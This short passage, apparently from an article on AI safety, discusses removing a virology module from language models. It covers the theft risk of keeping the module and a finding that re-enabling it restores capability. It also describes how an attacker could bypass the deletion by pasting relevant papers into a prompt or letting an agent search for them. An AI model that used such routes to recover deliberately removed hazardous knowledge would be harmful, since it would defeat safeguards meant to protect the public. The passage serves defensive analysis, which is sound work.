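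What happens to the deleted module also matters. Nobody can switch a virology module back on if the developer publishes the model without it, but if the developer keeps the module to serve approved customers, anyone who steals the complete model gets the skill too. Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module back on restored performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model.

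An attacker may be able to get around the deletion without changing the weights. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model with a deleted subject could still use information about it in a prompt, as models trained on filtered data can. Somebody could paste in the relevant papers, or an agent with a search tool could find them. A developer who wants to prevent this would also have to control what the agent can read.
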